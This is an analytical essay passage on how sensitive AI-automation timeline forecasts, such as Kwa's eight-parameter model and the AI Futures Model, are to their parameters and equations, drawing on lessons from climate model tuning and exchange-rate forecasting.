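Variance-based analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' and the statistician Andrea Saltelli did much to develop, avoids this by varying all the parameters at once. Its basic measure is the first-order index of a parameter X for an output Y:

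S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y|X] is the average output when X is fixed at one value and every other parameter varies over its range. X has a large effect on the output if these averages differ a lot across values of X.

In the toy model, assume that the four combinations are equally likely. The average date is then 49.5 months away, with a variance of 214.75. According to gsa-module's software documentation page *Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices*, a parameter's index measures how much of the output's variance would go away if the parameter were fixed. The two columns, which differ in doubling time, average 36 and 63 months. Each is 13.5 from the overall average, so the variance of the column averages is 13.5² = 182.25, and the index for the doubling time is 182.25 / 214.75, or 0.85. The rows, which differ in the number of doublings, average 44 and 55 months, which gives an index of 0.14. The interaction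 between the two parameters accounts for the remaining 0.01. Learning the true doubling time would remove about 85% of the variance on average, so a researcher with limited time should study that first.

In the example with the stalls, if the four combinations are again equally likely, each parameter has an index of one third, and the remaining third comes from their interaction. The total-effect index, which Toshimitsu Homma and Saltelli proposed, adds interactions to a parameter's own share, giving two thirds for each parameter. Only a parameter with a total effect near zero is safe to ignore. SimCenter, an American centre for simulating natural hazards, similarly argues in a lecture note for covering the whole range of the inputs, since a straight-line fit misses curved relationships.

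All these indices depend on the ranges the modeller supplies. If the modeller in the toy example were wrongly certain that a doubling takes 4 months, the index would be 0 for the doubling time and 1 for the number of doublings. The analysis divides up only the uncertainty the modeller has stated, which may leave out the most important kind.

AI forecasters have mostly used rougher methods. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides 10,000 random runs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a second set of runs with more aggressive assumptions about the training requirement, and a ranking of the parameters by importance, which Epoch describes as superficial.

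### A model with 8 parameters instead of 33

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a more informative analysis in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa had written a summary of the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. More complex models can be more accurate, Kwa notes, but they are also easier to overfit and harder to understand. The replacement took about 15 hours to build and write up, and has 8 parameters and three equations:

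research output: R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

software progress: dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

automation: f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E) )

L is human research labour, C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is C × S.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. Kwa assumes that AI is never the bottleneck, so the pace depends on the tasks left to people. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research output rises with labour and computing power, respectively.

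Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of software, R / S^β. As software improves, the same amount of research produces slower growth, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The third equation uses σ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, so a high 1/v means slow automation. The three equations form a loop, since more effective compute automates more tasks, which speeds up research, which raises effective compute.

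| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
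| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slows from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

Kwa calls the parameter ranges "basically educated guesses". With parameters drawn at random from them, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of findings. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

Kwa fixed each parameter at a series of values, drew the others at random, and plotted the median date. This is the calculation behind the first-order index, with medians in place of averages. High β and high 1/v delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects.

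By rough arithmetic, the forecast date depends much more on 1/v than on the starting share of automated tasks. Suppose AI does 37.5% of tasks at the start of 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. To reach 99%, the expression inside σ has to rise by about 5.1. If 1/v is 2.85, also the middle of its range, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(5.1 × 2.85), or about two million. It now grows by a factor of 13 a year (5 from software times 2.6 from computing power), so at a constant pace AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in late 2031. The date moves to the end of 2028 if 1/v is 1.5, and to spring 2034 if it is 4.2. Raising the starting share from 25% to 50% changes the date by only about 1.2 years.

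The other important parameter, β, determines whether that pace can last. For software to keep improving fivefold each year, research output has to grow by a factor of 5^β each year, which is 1.6 if β is 0.3 and 5 if β is 1. With the middle values for the exponents, growth in staff and computing power supplies a factor of about 2.2 a year until 2029 and about 1.6 in 2030. Automation has to supply the rest, but going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises research output by a factor of only about 2.4 in total, because the exponent on labour is about 0.2. Software progress must therefore slow down if β is high.

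Kwa also explains that labour's share of the exponents matters so little because computing power is growing quickly and automation makes effective labour grow quickly too.

The median stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and setting β to 0.9 gives a median of only 2034. From this and other variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

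That conclusion is stronger than the analysis supports. Kwa gives ranges for five of the eight inputs and a single value or path for the other three, so the analysis can't attribute any of the uncertainty to those three. One of them, the growth of software efficiency, has a single value even though Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties in any such forecast. In the rough arithmetic above, growth of 3 times a year instead of 5 moves the date to early 2033, and growth of 10 times moves it to mid-2030. The other two fixed inputs are the paths of labour and computing power, and a slowdown in both around 2030 is part of what Kwa means by a wall.

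### A growth factor that moves the date by 21 years

Kwa built the simpler model partly because of a parameter in the AI Futures Model called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, and so whether growth is superexponential. According to METR, changing this factor could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

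Such a large swing is what one would expect from repeated multiplication. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months. With a first doubling of 5 months:

| Each doubling compared with the last | 10 doublings | 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 33 months | 40 months |
| The same | 50 months | 75 months |
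| 10% longer | 80 months | 159 months |

If each doubling is 10% shorter, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 50 months. The factor also matters more when the requirement is further away, so its effect depends on another uncertain parameter. (The AI Futures Model applies the factor to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the compounding is the same.)

In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth in his own settings, which moved the Automated Coder about five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months from recent data, the date was 2030. He doubted that he should hold the other parameters fixed, though, because changing the shape of the trend also changes what a given horizon means, and so which horizon an Automated Coder needs. Changing one parameter at a time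 can therefore produce combinations that nobody believes.

The April 2026 revision is another example. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his median for the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his horizon requirement from three years to one. Lifland cut only the doubling time, to 4.5 months, yet his date moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's changes reflected new data and, for the requirement, how impressed he was by a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6.

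By August the AI Futures Project agreed that setting the requirement through time horizons had "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential, and it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The project now prefers uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and offers a simple version with three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

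months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂( (uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028 when counted from August 2026. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, so the requirement affects the date much less here than it does in time-horizon forecasts.

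The present uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks was biased downwards. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey. In the formula, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. This is still a wide range, but researchers can measure how much AI speeds up programmers today, whereas nobody can yet measure how hard it will be to double the time horizon in 2028.

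The project found that anchoring the model to time horizons, uplift or revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason. The same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

### Should infinite compute give infinite progress?

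Another way to test the equations is to set an input to an extreme value and check whether the result makes sense. Kwa and Lifland disagree about one such case. Kwa's first equation calculates research output by raising labour and computing power each to a power and multiplying the results, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. If computing power becomes infinite while labour stays the same, so does research output. When Kwa asked why the AI Futures Model doesn't use this form, Lifland objected that infinite progress from a fixed staff is implausible.

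The AI Futures Model uses a more general form with a parameter ρ for how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, the production function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input puts a ceiling on research output. The project's median for ρ is about −0.15, and its plausible range includes zero. The table shows how much research output rises in each case when only computing power grows.

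| Growth in computing power, labour fixed | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.8 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 46 times |
| Infinite | Infinite | 102 times |

In the METR note, Kwa's first reply is that the limit isn't so implausible. Kwa estimates that with infinite compute, developers would reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and might then need only months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years at current compute levels. But this changes the question, because Lifland's objection holds labour fixed and Kwa's scenario lets compute supply it.

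The second reply is better. The ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over Kwa's forecast period, and it stays near its starting value in the runs that reach 99% automation around 2034. The two forms differ little over that range (first two rows of the table), so the equation could still give a good date for 2032 even if it is wrong as the ratio goes to infinity.

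However, this reply also depends on Kwa's assumption that AI never automates every task, which means human labour always limits the total. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually automates all coding. Coding labour can then grow as fast as the supply of AI, and the ratio can go far beyond 100. The value of ρ matters much more there, so Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable simplification in Kwa's model but a risky one in the AI Futures Model.

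The AI Futures Project uses a similar limiting argument to defend superexponential time horizons. If AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen under exponential growth. Kokotajlo admits that the horizon could become infinite through a sudden jump instead of a smooth curve. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect the trend to steepen eventually, but little basis for estimating how steep it will be over the next few years, which determines the date.

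### Five years from changes to the equations

Varying the parameters doesn't test the equations that connect them, and the largest recent revision to an AI forecast came mostly from the equations. With median parameters and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Model gives December 2031 for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project divided the difference into four parts:

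| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years | Structure, and a coding error |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | About 1 year | Structure |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Projections of inputs |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year | Parameters, with 0.6 years from new data |

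About three of the five years came from structure and the error, and only about seven months from observing that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected.

The result in the first row has two causes. One is that the old model left out diminishing returns to software research, which in Kwa's notation means setting β to zero. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would improve at twice the rate forever. If software normally improved 5 times a year, it would be 125 times better after three years than it would otherwise have been. If β is 0.5, it would be only about 3.7 times better after three years and never more than 4 times better. The project's members wrote that they hadn't realised they were assuming no diminishing returns.

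The second cause was that the old model overestimated AI's contribution when filling in the period between the present and the superhuman coder. About half of the overestimate came from a bug and half from an optimistic choice of method.

A sensitivity analysis of the old model would have shown little of this. Changing its most disputed assumption, whether growth is exponential or superexponential, moved the date by 20 months. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median.

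The size of each of the four parts can depend on the order in which the modeller makes the changes, so the exact split deserves some caution. In the toy model, going from 10 doublings at 7 months each to 8 doublings at 4 months each saves 38 months. The change in the number of doublings accounts for 14 of those months if it is made first and 8 if it is made second. The gap between the modelling and data shares is large enough that a different order would probably not change which is bigger.

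Modellers can test structure more systematically by writing a more general equation that includes the rival versions as special cases. For example, setting β = 0 gives the old assumption about software research, and setting ρ = 0 gives Cobb-Douglas. Varying β and ρ tests the structure along with the parameters. This works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of, and the AI 2027 team hadn't thought of β.

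### Parameters and structure in climate economics

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) directly compared the two kinds of uncertainty in six models that combine the economy with the climate. Some of the models treat the world as a single economy, and others divide it into as many as 16 regions. The study used three parameters that could be varied in every model: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

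Each modelling team ran its model with five values of each of three parameters, or 125 combinations. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a simple quadratic formula to each model's results, so that they could draw a million random sets of parameters without rerunning the slow original models. The probability distribution for economic growth came from a survey that 13 experts completed. They applied the same distributions to every model, so any remaining difference between the models' results had to come from their structure and their differing baselines.

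The models agreed fairly well on warming by 2100, with medians from 3.6 to 4.2 °C. The middle 80% of outcomes within a single model covered a range 1.9 to 2.7 °C wide, depending on the model, and the typical standard deviation within a model was 0.91 °C. If the choice of model were treated as a parameter, medians this close together would give it a first-order index of at most about 0.1. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that parameter uncertainty mattered more than structural uncertainty.

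The conclusion is weaker for the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne. Only three of the six models could estimate it, and one of them, FUND, gave values about ten times lower than the other two because it uses a different formula for damage from warming. How much a model's structure matters can therefore depend on which output is being compared.

Shared calibration may also explain some of the agreement on warming. All six models started with a climate sensitivity close to 3 °C, and some teams constrained their models to fit the historical temperature record. When the researchers raised the climate sensitivity by 1 °C, the effect on warming by 2100 differed between models by a factor of two and a half. AI forecasting models have no such record to constrain them, so there is less reason to expect their structure to have little effect on their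 forecasts.

Researchers could run the same experiment on AI models, borrowing the climate study's way of handling models that lack common parameters. The climate models represented technology so differently that no single productivity parameter fitted them all, so Gillingham and colleagues asked each team to adjust its own technology settings until output per person changed by a set amount. AI modellers could adjust each model until effective compute grew at the same rate, and then compare the dates. They would also have to agree on which event's date to compare, a step the climate modellers didn't need because they all already measured warming in degrees.

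### What fragile and stable results prove

A swing from 2028 to 2049 means that the central date depends heavily on the modelers' estimate of one parameter, for which they have little data. This doesn't make the model wrong, because the real date may depend just as heavily on whether long tasks get progressively easier for AI. If so, a model with a narrow range would be overconfident. Removing the parameter, as Kwa did, doesn't remove the uncertainty. Some of it reappears in 1/v, whose range alone moves the date by about five years in the rough arithmetic above.

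A forecast's sensitivity to its assumptions counts against a forecaster who publishes a narrow range. If the plausible values of one parameter move the date by twenty years, a forecaster who publishes a five-year range needs to argue that most of those values are unlikely. Critics can check for that argument before the outcome is known.

A stable date is limited evidence that a model is right. A model that gives 2040 for any inputs would pass every sensitivity test. The superexponential curve in the AI 2027 model had a similar fault, because its date barely depended on the starting time horizon. A model can also be stable because it has no parameter for something important, such as the shortage of training data that Lifland adjusts for by hand.

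Gillingham and colleagues list seven sources of uncertainty in climate economics, including coding errors and mistaken theories. Their study measures uncertainty about parameters and, to a limited extent, about model structure. The AI 2027 model had both a coding error and a mistaken theory of software progress. Finding such faults takes a careful reading of the code and equations, or a comparison with past data. Kwa doubts that such a comparison is feasible for the simpler model because AI automated so little research before 2025.

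## Postdiction in climate science and macroeconomics

Postdiction can expose faults that a sensitivity analysis misses. Climate scientists and economists have tested models on past data for decades, and many of the periods their models forecast have since passed, so their experience shows how reliably a model that matches past data also forecasts the future.

### A match counts for more if the model could have missed

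Suppose two models are used to explain a century's warming, which turned out to be 1.0 degrees. Both fit the observation, but the rigid model's equations allow only values from 0.8 to 1.2, while the flexible model can produce anything from 0 to 4, depending on the value of a parameter that nobody has measured.

If each model spreads its probability evenly over its range, the rigid model gave a 25% chance to a result between 0.95 and 1.05, and the flexible model gave it 2.5%. The likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the rigid model, so someone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should now give the rigid model a 91% probability. An observation of 2.0 would have refuted the rigid model but not the flexible one.

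The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, give the general rule. To find how probable a model made the data, take each possible value of its parameters and multiply two numbers, then add up the results:

P(data | model) = sum over parameter values of P(data | value) × P(value | model)

The last term is the probability of that parameter value before anyone looks at the data. The flexible model loses because it assigns nine tenths of its probability to parameter values that would have missed.

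The size of the penalty depends on what the modeller knew beforehand. If laboratory measurements had already led the modeller to assign a 50% chance to the values that produce 0.8 to 1.2, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 2:1.

Comparing the models after tuning (adjusting the parameters until the output matches known data) gives the wrong answer. A modeller can tune the flexible model to produce exactly 1.0, which is also the rigid model's central value. The two then look equally good, even though the data are 10 times as likely under the rigid model.

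### Seventeen climate projections

Old forecasts avoid this problem, because nobody could have tuned them to data that didn't exist yet. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake et al., 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with measured temperatures. The projections come from eleven papers and the first three reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that came sooner.

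Ten of the 17 projections matched observed warming within the margin of uncertainty. Four were too high and three were too low.

A climate projection can go wrong in two ways, though. The modeller can misjudge how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit, or the model can miscalculate the warming those emissions cause. Climate scientists measure the push that emissions give to the climate as a "forcing", in watts per square metre. Even a model with perfect physics will project the wrong warming if its modeller assumed the wrong forcing.

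James Hansen's 1988 climate projections overestimated warming partly because they overestimated the growth in forcing. In the scenario his team called perhaps the most plausible, the world warmed 54% more than it really did, but forcing also grew 27% faster. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the scenario overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

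Hausfather and colleagues made this correction for every projection by comparing

warming per unit of forcing = change in temperature / change in forcing

in the model and in the real world. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections matched. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change at all.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
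|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, most plausible scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average didn't rise, because the correction also lowered some scores. Mitchell's 1970 projection has the second-best score on temperature but one of the worst on warming per unit of forcing. Like several others from the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once. This ignores the slow warming of the oceans, so the projected warming per unit of forcing was too high. The projection also left out every pollutant except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled, which is why the temperature score was so good.

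The count of 10 out of 17 is the relevant one for someone who needed to know the temperature in 2017, because that required the emissions to be right as well. The count of 14 is more useful for choosing equations for the next forecast, because better emissions estimates can go into the same equations.

Neither count comes from 17 independent tests. Five of the projections come from two papers by Hansen's team, and three of those five are alternative scenarios run on one model. Some of the matches are also easy to get. The third IPCC report's projection was tested against only 16 years of data, and its skill per unit of forcing could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. One of the four evaluators, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but the evaluators published their code and data so that others can check the work.

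Separating errors in the inputs from errors in the equations would also be useful for AI models. Growth in computing power and research staff corresponds to the forcing in a climate model. About one year of the AI Futures Project's five-year revision came from lowering its projections of those two inputs. To test the equations, a critic would need to run them with the computing power companies actually bought. The separation is less clean than in climate science because AI speeds up AI research in most of these models, so the equations being tested produce part of their own input.

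### How climate modellers tune

Present-day climate models are much more complicated than Mitchell's, and their makers have a long temperature record to tune to. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why modellers can't avoid tuning. A global model typically divides the atmosphere into boxes 25 to 300 kilometres wide. Clouds are smaller than that, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas containing numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the average speed at which ice crystals fall through a whole box.

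Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre. A 5% error in that figure, or one watt per square metre, typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C, as much as all the warming since the industrial era began. Modellers therefore adjust the cloud parameters until the energy entering the planet roughly balances the energy leaving it. In a 2014 survey, 22 of 23 modelling centres reported tuning their parameters.

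Tuning to twentieth-century warming is more controversial. In the same survey, 35% of the centres rated that warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30% said they wouldn't consider it at all.

The worry is that two models can match the past for incompatible reasons. Roughly,

warming = forcing / forcing needed per degree

Scientists know the warming effect of greenhouse gases fairly well. They are much less sure about aerosols, the small airborne particles from industry that cool the planet and offset part of that warming. A modeller can therefore pair a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling, or an insensitive climate with weak cooling. Here are two invented models with values in a realistic range:

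| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing so far (watts per square metre) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Forcing needed per degree | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.86 °C |
| Warming after 3 more watts of greenhouse forcing | 2.4 °C | 3.0 °C |

We can't tell A from B by how well they fit the past, yet their forecasts differ by more than half a degree. In 2007, Jeffrey Kiehl found the same pattern in real models. The more sensitive ones tended to have weaker total forcing, which made their simulations of the past more alike than they should have been. Hourdin and colleagues think some teams may have tuned their models to match the historical record, deliberately or not, though they note that the next generation of models showed the pattern less clearly.

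A team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany has openly described tuning its climate model to match observed warming. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) compared three differently tuned but plausible versions of the model and found that tuning affected its climate sensitivity less than the team had expected. The team then corrected some programming errors, and the sensitivity doubled to about 7 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) explain in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* that the old version had already warmed more than the real world, so the corrected one was bound to warm too much. The team therefore aimed for a sensitivity of about 3 °C, mostly by making shallow clouds mix more with the air around them, and ended at 2.8 °C. A hundred simulations with the tuned model then followed the observed warming very well.

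That match shows that the tuning worked, but it can't show that 2.8 °C is right, since the team chose that target to get the match. Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match with the past necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection. The episode also means that the older model's more ordinary sensitivity had depended partly on bugs, and that the reassuring 2012 result held for one version of the model but not for its successor.

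More detailed data, such as the timing of warming, can sometimes distinguish between models that match the same total warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-equation model to estimate what would have happened if they had kept the 7 °C sensitivity and more than doubled the aerosol cooling. Total warming came out about right, but the simulated temperatures were too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s, because aerosol cooling levelled off after the 1970s while greenhouse gases kept rising.

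Tuning can also improve a model's fit while making its physics worse. Researchers at the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory had a model that warmed too little over the twentieth century. They could fix this by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but the size they needed was smaller than observations support. *A caveat note on tuning in the development of coupled climate models* reports a pilot study with a simplified climate model in which tuning could improve the match with the past without significantly improving projections of the future.

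It is uncertain how common precise tuning is. In 2016 a magazine article suggested that nearly every model had been fitted closely to the twentieth-century record. Schmidt objected on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2016) that the models in one large international comparison simulated warming of 0.25 to 1.17 °C over the century, which is far too wide a spread for precise tuning. This is a good argument against the claim that nearly every model was closely fitted, and it also means that some of the models matched the past poorly.

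### Can the same data count twice?

Many climate scientists hold that data used for tuning can't also support the model. The philosopher John Worrall defended a version of this rule in 2010. He argued that when a scientist already accepts a general theory and uses data to fill in its details, the data support the detailed version but not the general theory. In the earlier example, the owner of the flexible model can use the observation of 1.0 to choose a parameter value, but the observation is no reason to believe the flexible model itself, which could have fit any observation from 0 to 4.

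Steele and Werndl disagree with the general rule. On their account, the scientist uses the data once, to update the probability of every version of every model together. This update both tunes the models and tests them against one another. A general model becomes more probable relative to its rival if its versions fit better on average, or if the versions that fit were already plausible.

Their example is a 2002 study that compared climate models driven only by human influences with models that also included natural ones, such as the sun and volcanoes. The versions that best fitted the temperature record all included natural influences. The same record narrowed the likely strength of aerosol cooling. So the same data were used to tune a parameter and gave a reason to prefer models with natural influences.

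Steele and Werndl do forbid counting evidence again after it has shaped one's opinion. They compare this to a detective who names a suspect because of an earring and some hair at the crime scene, then becomes more confident after considering the same earring and hair again. If the data favour a model by 10 to 1, counting them twice would give 100 to 1. This mistake is easy to make when a modeller has known the historical record for years, because the record has probably shaped the choice of equations as well as the parameters.

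The philosopher Mathias Frisch gives a different reason to prefer predictions. In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014), he argues that success in prediction can show that a model has good features that are hard to detect directly, and that a fit obtained by tuning is weaker evidence of them. Suppose two teams' models match a record equally closely, but one team published its model before the record existed, while the other tried two hundred combinations of equations and kept the best. An outsider usually can't see the second team's discarded attempts or judge which assumptions it bent to get the fit, so the outsider should trust the first team's model more.

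The two sides are closer in practice than they look. If two rival models are both flexible enough to match anything, Steele and Werndl's formula gives a ratio of 1 to 1, which is consistent with Worrall's view that the match supports neither. They disagree when one of the rivals could have failed to match the data. In that case the match is informative, as the formula implies, but using the formula requires the probability that each parameter value had before anyone saw the data. Modellers rarely record these probabilities, which are hard to reconstruct honestly afterwards. Frisch's preference for predictions is a sensible response to that difficulty.

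A common compromise is cross-validation, in which the modeller tunes the model to part of the data, checks how well it predicts the rest, and repeats this with a different part held out each time. In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), Steele and Werndl accept that this method upholds part of the traditional rule. Cross-validation helps against a model with too many adjustable parameters, but it does less against a modeller who had already seen all the data when choosing the equations.

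### Exchange rates and the random walk

Economists use a version of postdiction called an out-of-sample test. They estimate a model's parameters on data up to some month, forecast the following months, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Then they add another month of data and repeat the process.

In a famous example, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three leading models of exchange rates. The models explain a currency's price by differences between two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also includes trade balances. All three had fit the data used to estimate them reasonably well.

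Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They made forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead, starting from November 1976 in the data, for the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the British pound, the Japanese yen and a weighted average of currencies. Their benchmark was a random walk, which has no parameters and forecasts that future exchange rates will equal today's.

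Meese and Rogoff gave the exchange-rate models the actual future values of money supply, income and the other inputs, which separated input error from model error. Hausfather and colleagues did the same for climate models, and the correction made those models look better. Even with actual inputs, none of the exchange-rate models had a smaller typical error than the random walk at any horizon in the main comparison.

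A variant of the test, which replaced money supplies and incomes with price levels, gives an idea of the margins for the dollar against the mark:

| Months ahead | Random walk | Three economic models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7% | 9.8%, 11.3% and 10.5% |
| 12 | 13.0% | 15.3%, 16.9% and 17.5% |

The random walk was a poor forecaster too, with a typical error of 18% for the yen a year ahead, but the models were no better. Meese and Rogoff found a few exceptions, such as a 2% improvement for the weighted average of currencies a year ahead with a different measure of expected inflation. They tried so many combinations that a few would probably beat the random walk by luck.

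A correct model can forecast badly if it is estimated from only a few years of monthly data, because its parameters may be slightly wrong. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff tested whether such errors or the models themselves caused the failure. They took the parameters from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them, and tried a grid of plausible values. No combination beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months, though some did at longer ones. In *Was It Real?* (1985), they found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years.

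Flexibility also hurt the purely statistical forecasts. Meese and Rogoff tried a method that predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables, and the version with fewer variables forecast better. They explain that a restriction tends to improve forecasts even if it is only approximately correct. The random walk is the most restricted model, since it leaves nothing to estimate.

### Lucas's objection

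Meese and Rogoff list changes in government policy during the 1970s among the possible causes of the failure. The economist Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that such changes can break any relation fitted to past data, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

A simple example shows how. Suppose that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, because wages lag behind prices and hiring becomes cheap:

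unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For twenty years inflation varies around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. A statistician who knows nothing about expectations will find that the data fit

unemployment = 6% − ½ × inflation

The equation fits perfectly. The government reads it and decides to hold inflation at 6%, expecting unemployment of 3%. Unemployment falls for a while. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation three times as high as before.

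None of the tests described so far would have revealed the mistake. The statistician's equation is rigid, so its fit counts fully in its favor. It also passes an out-of-sample test on any of the twenty years, because expectations didn't change in any of them. More data from the old policy would only increase confidence in the equation.

Lucas wanted economists to model things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms, and to derive behaviour from them. Central banks later adopted models based on this idea, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to the policy they expect. These models forecast about as well as the alternatives, and sometimes better. According to the economists Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak, people took this as evidence that the models had captured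 how the economy works.

Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, asked instead how good the forecasts were in absolute terms. A standard DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly. It matched statistical methods and the judgement of professional forecasters only because they did equally poorly.

Edge and Gürkaynak don't conclude that the DSGE model is wrong, because their data come from the Great Moderation, the unusually calm decades that began in the mid-1980s. A central bank that reacts strongly whenever inflation starts to drift removes the predictable movements and leaves only surprises. In the same way, a good thermostat leaves only the temperature changes caused by unforeseen draughts, which even a perfect model of the heating system can't predict. The DSGE model itself implies that inflation should be unpredictable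 under strong policy, but Edge and Gürkaynak point out that a wrong model may imply the same. Both would forecast badly, so poor forecasts give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them, and forecasting ability in that period is a poor way to judge models.

### Does past fit predict future accuracy?

The exchange-rate models fit past data well but had no forecasting value. The climate projections have a much better record. The earliest ones relied mainly on the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat, which modellers could study without the temperature record and which no change in human behaviour could alter. Their success did not come from fitting past warming, because in the early 1970s there was little warming to fit, and many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

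Neither body of evidence directly shows whether, of two rival models, the one that fits the past better will also forecast better. Hausfather and colleagues compared projections with later temperatures, but did not check whether the models with the best hindcasts also made the most accurate projections. Climate scientists who give more weight to models with good past performance have to assume some link between hindcast accuracy and forecast accuracy.

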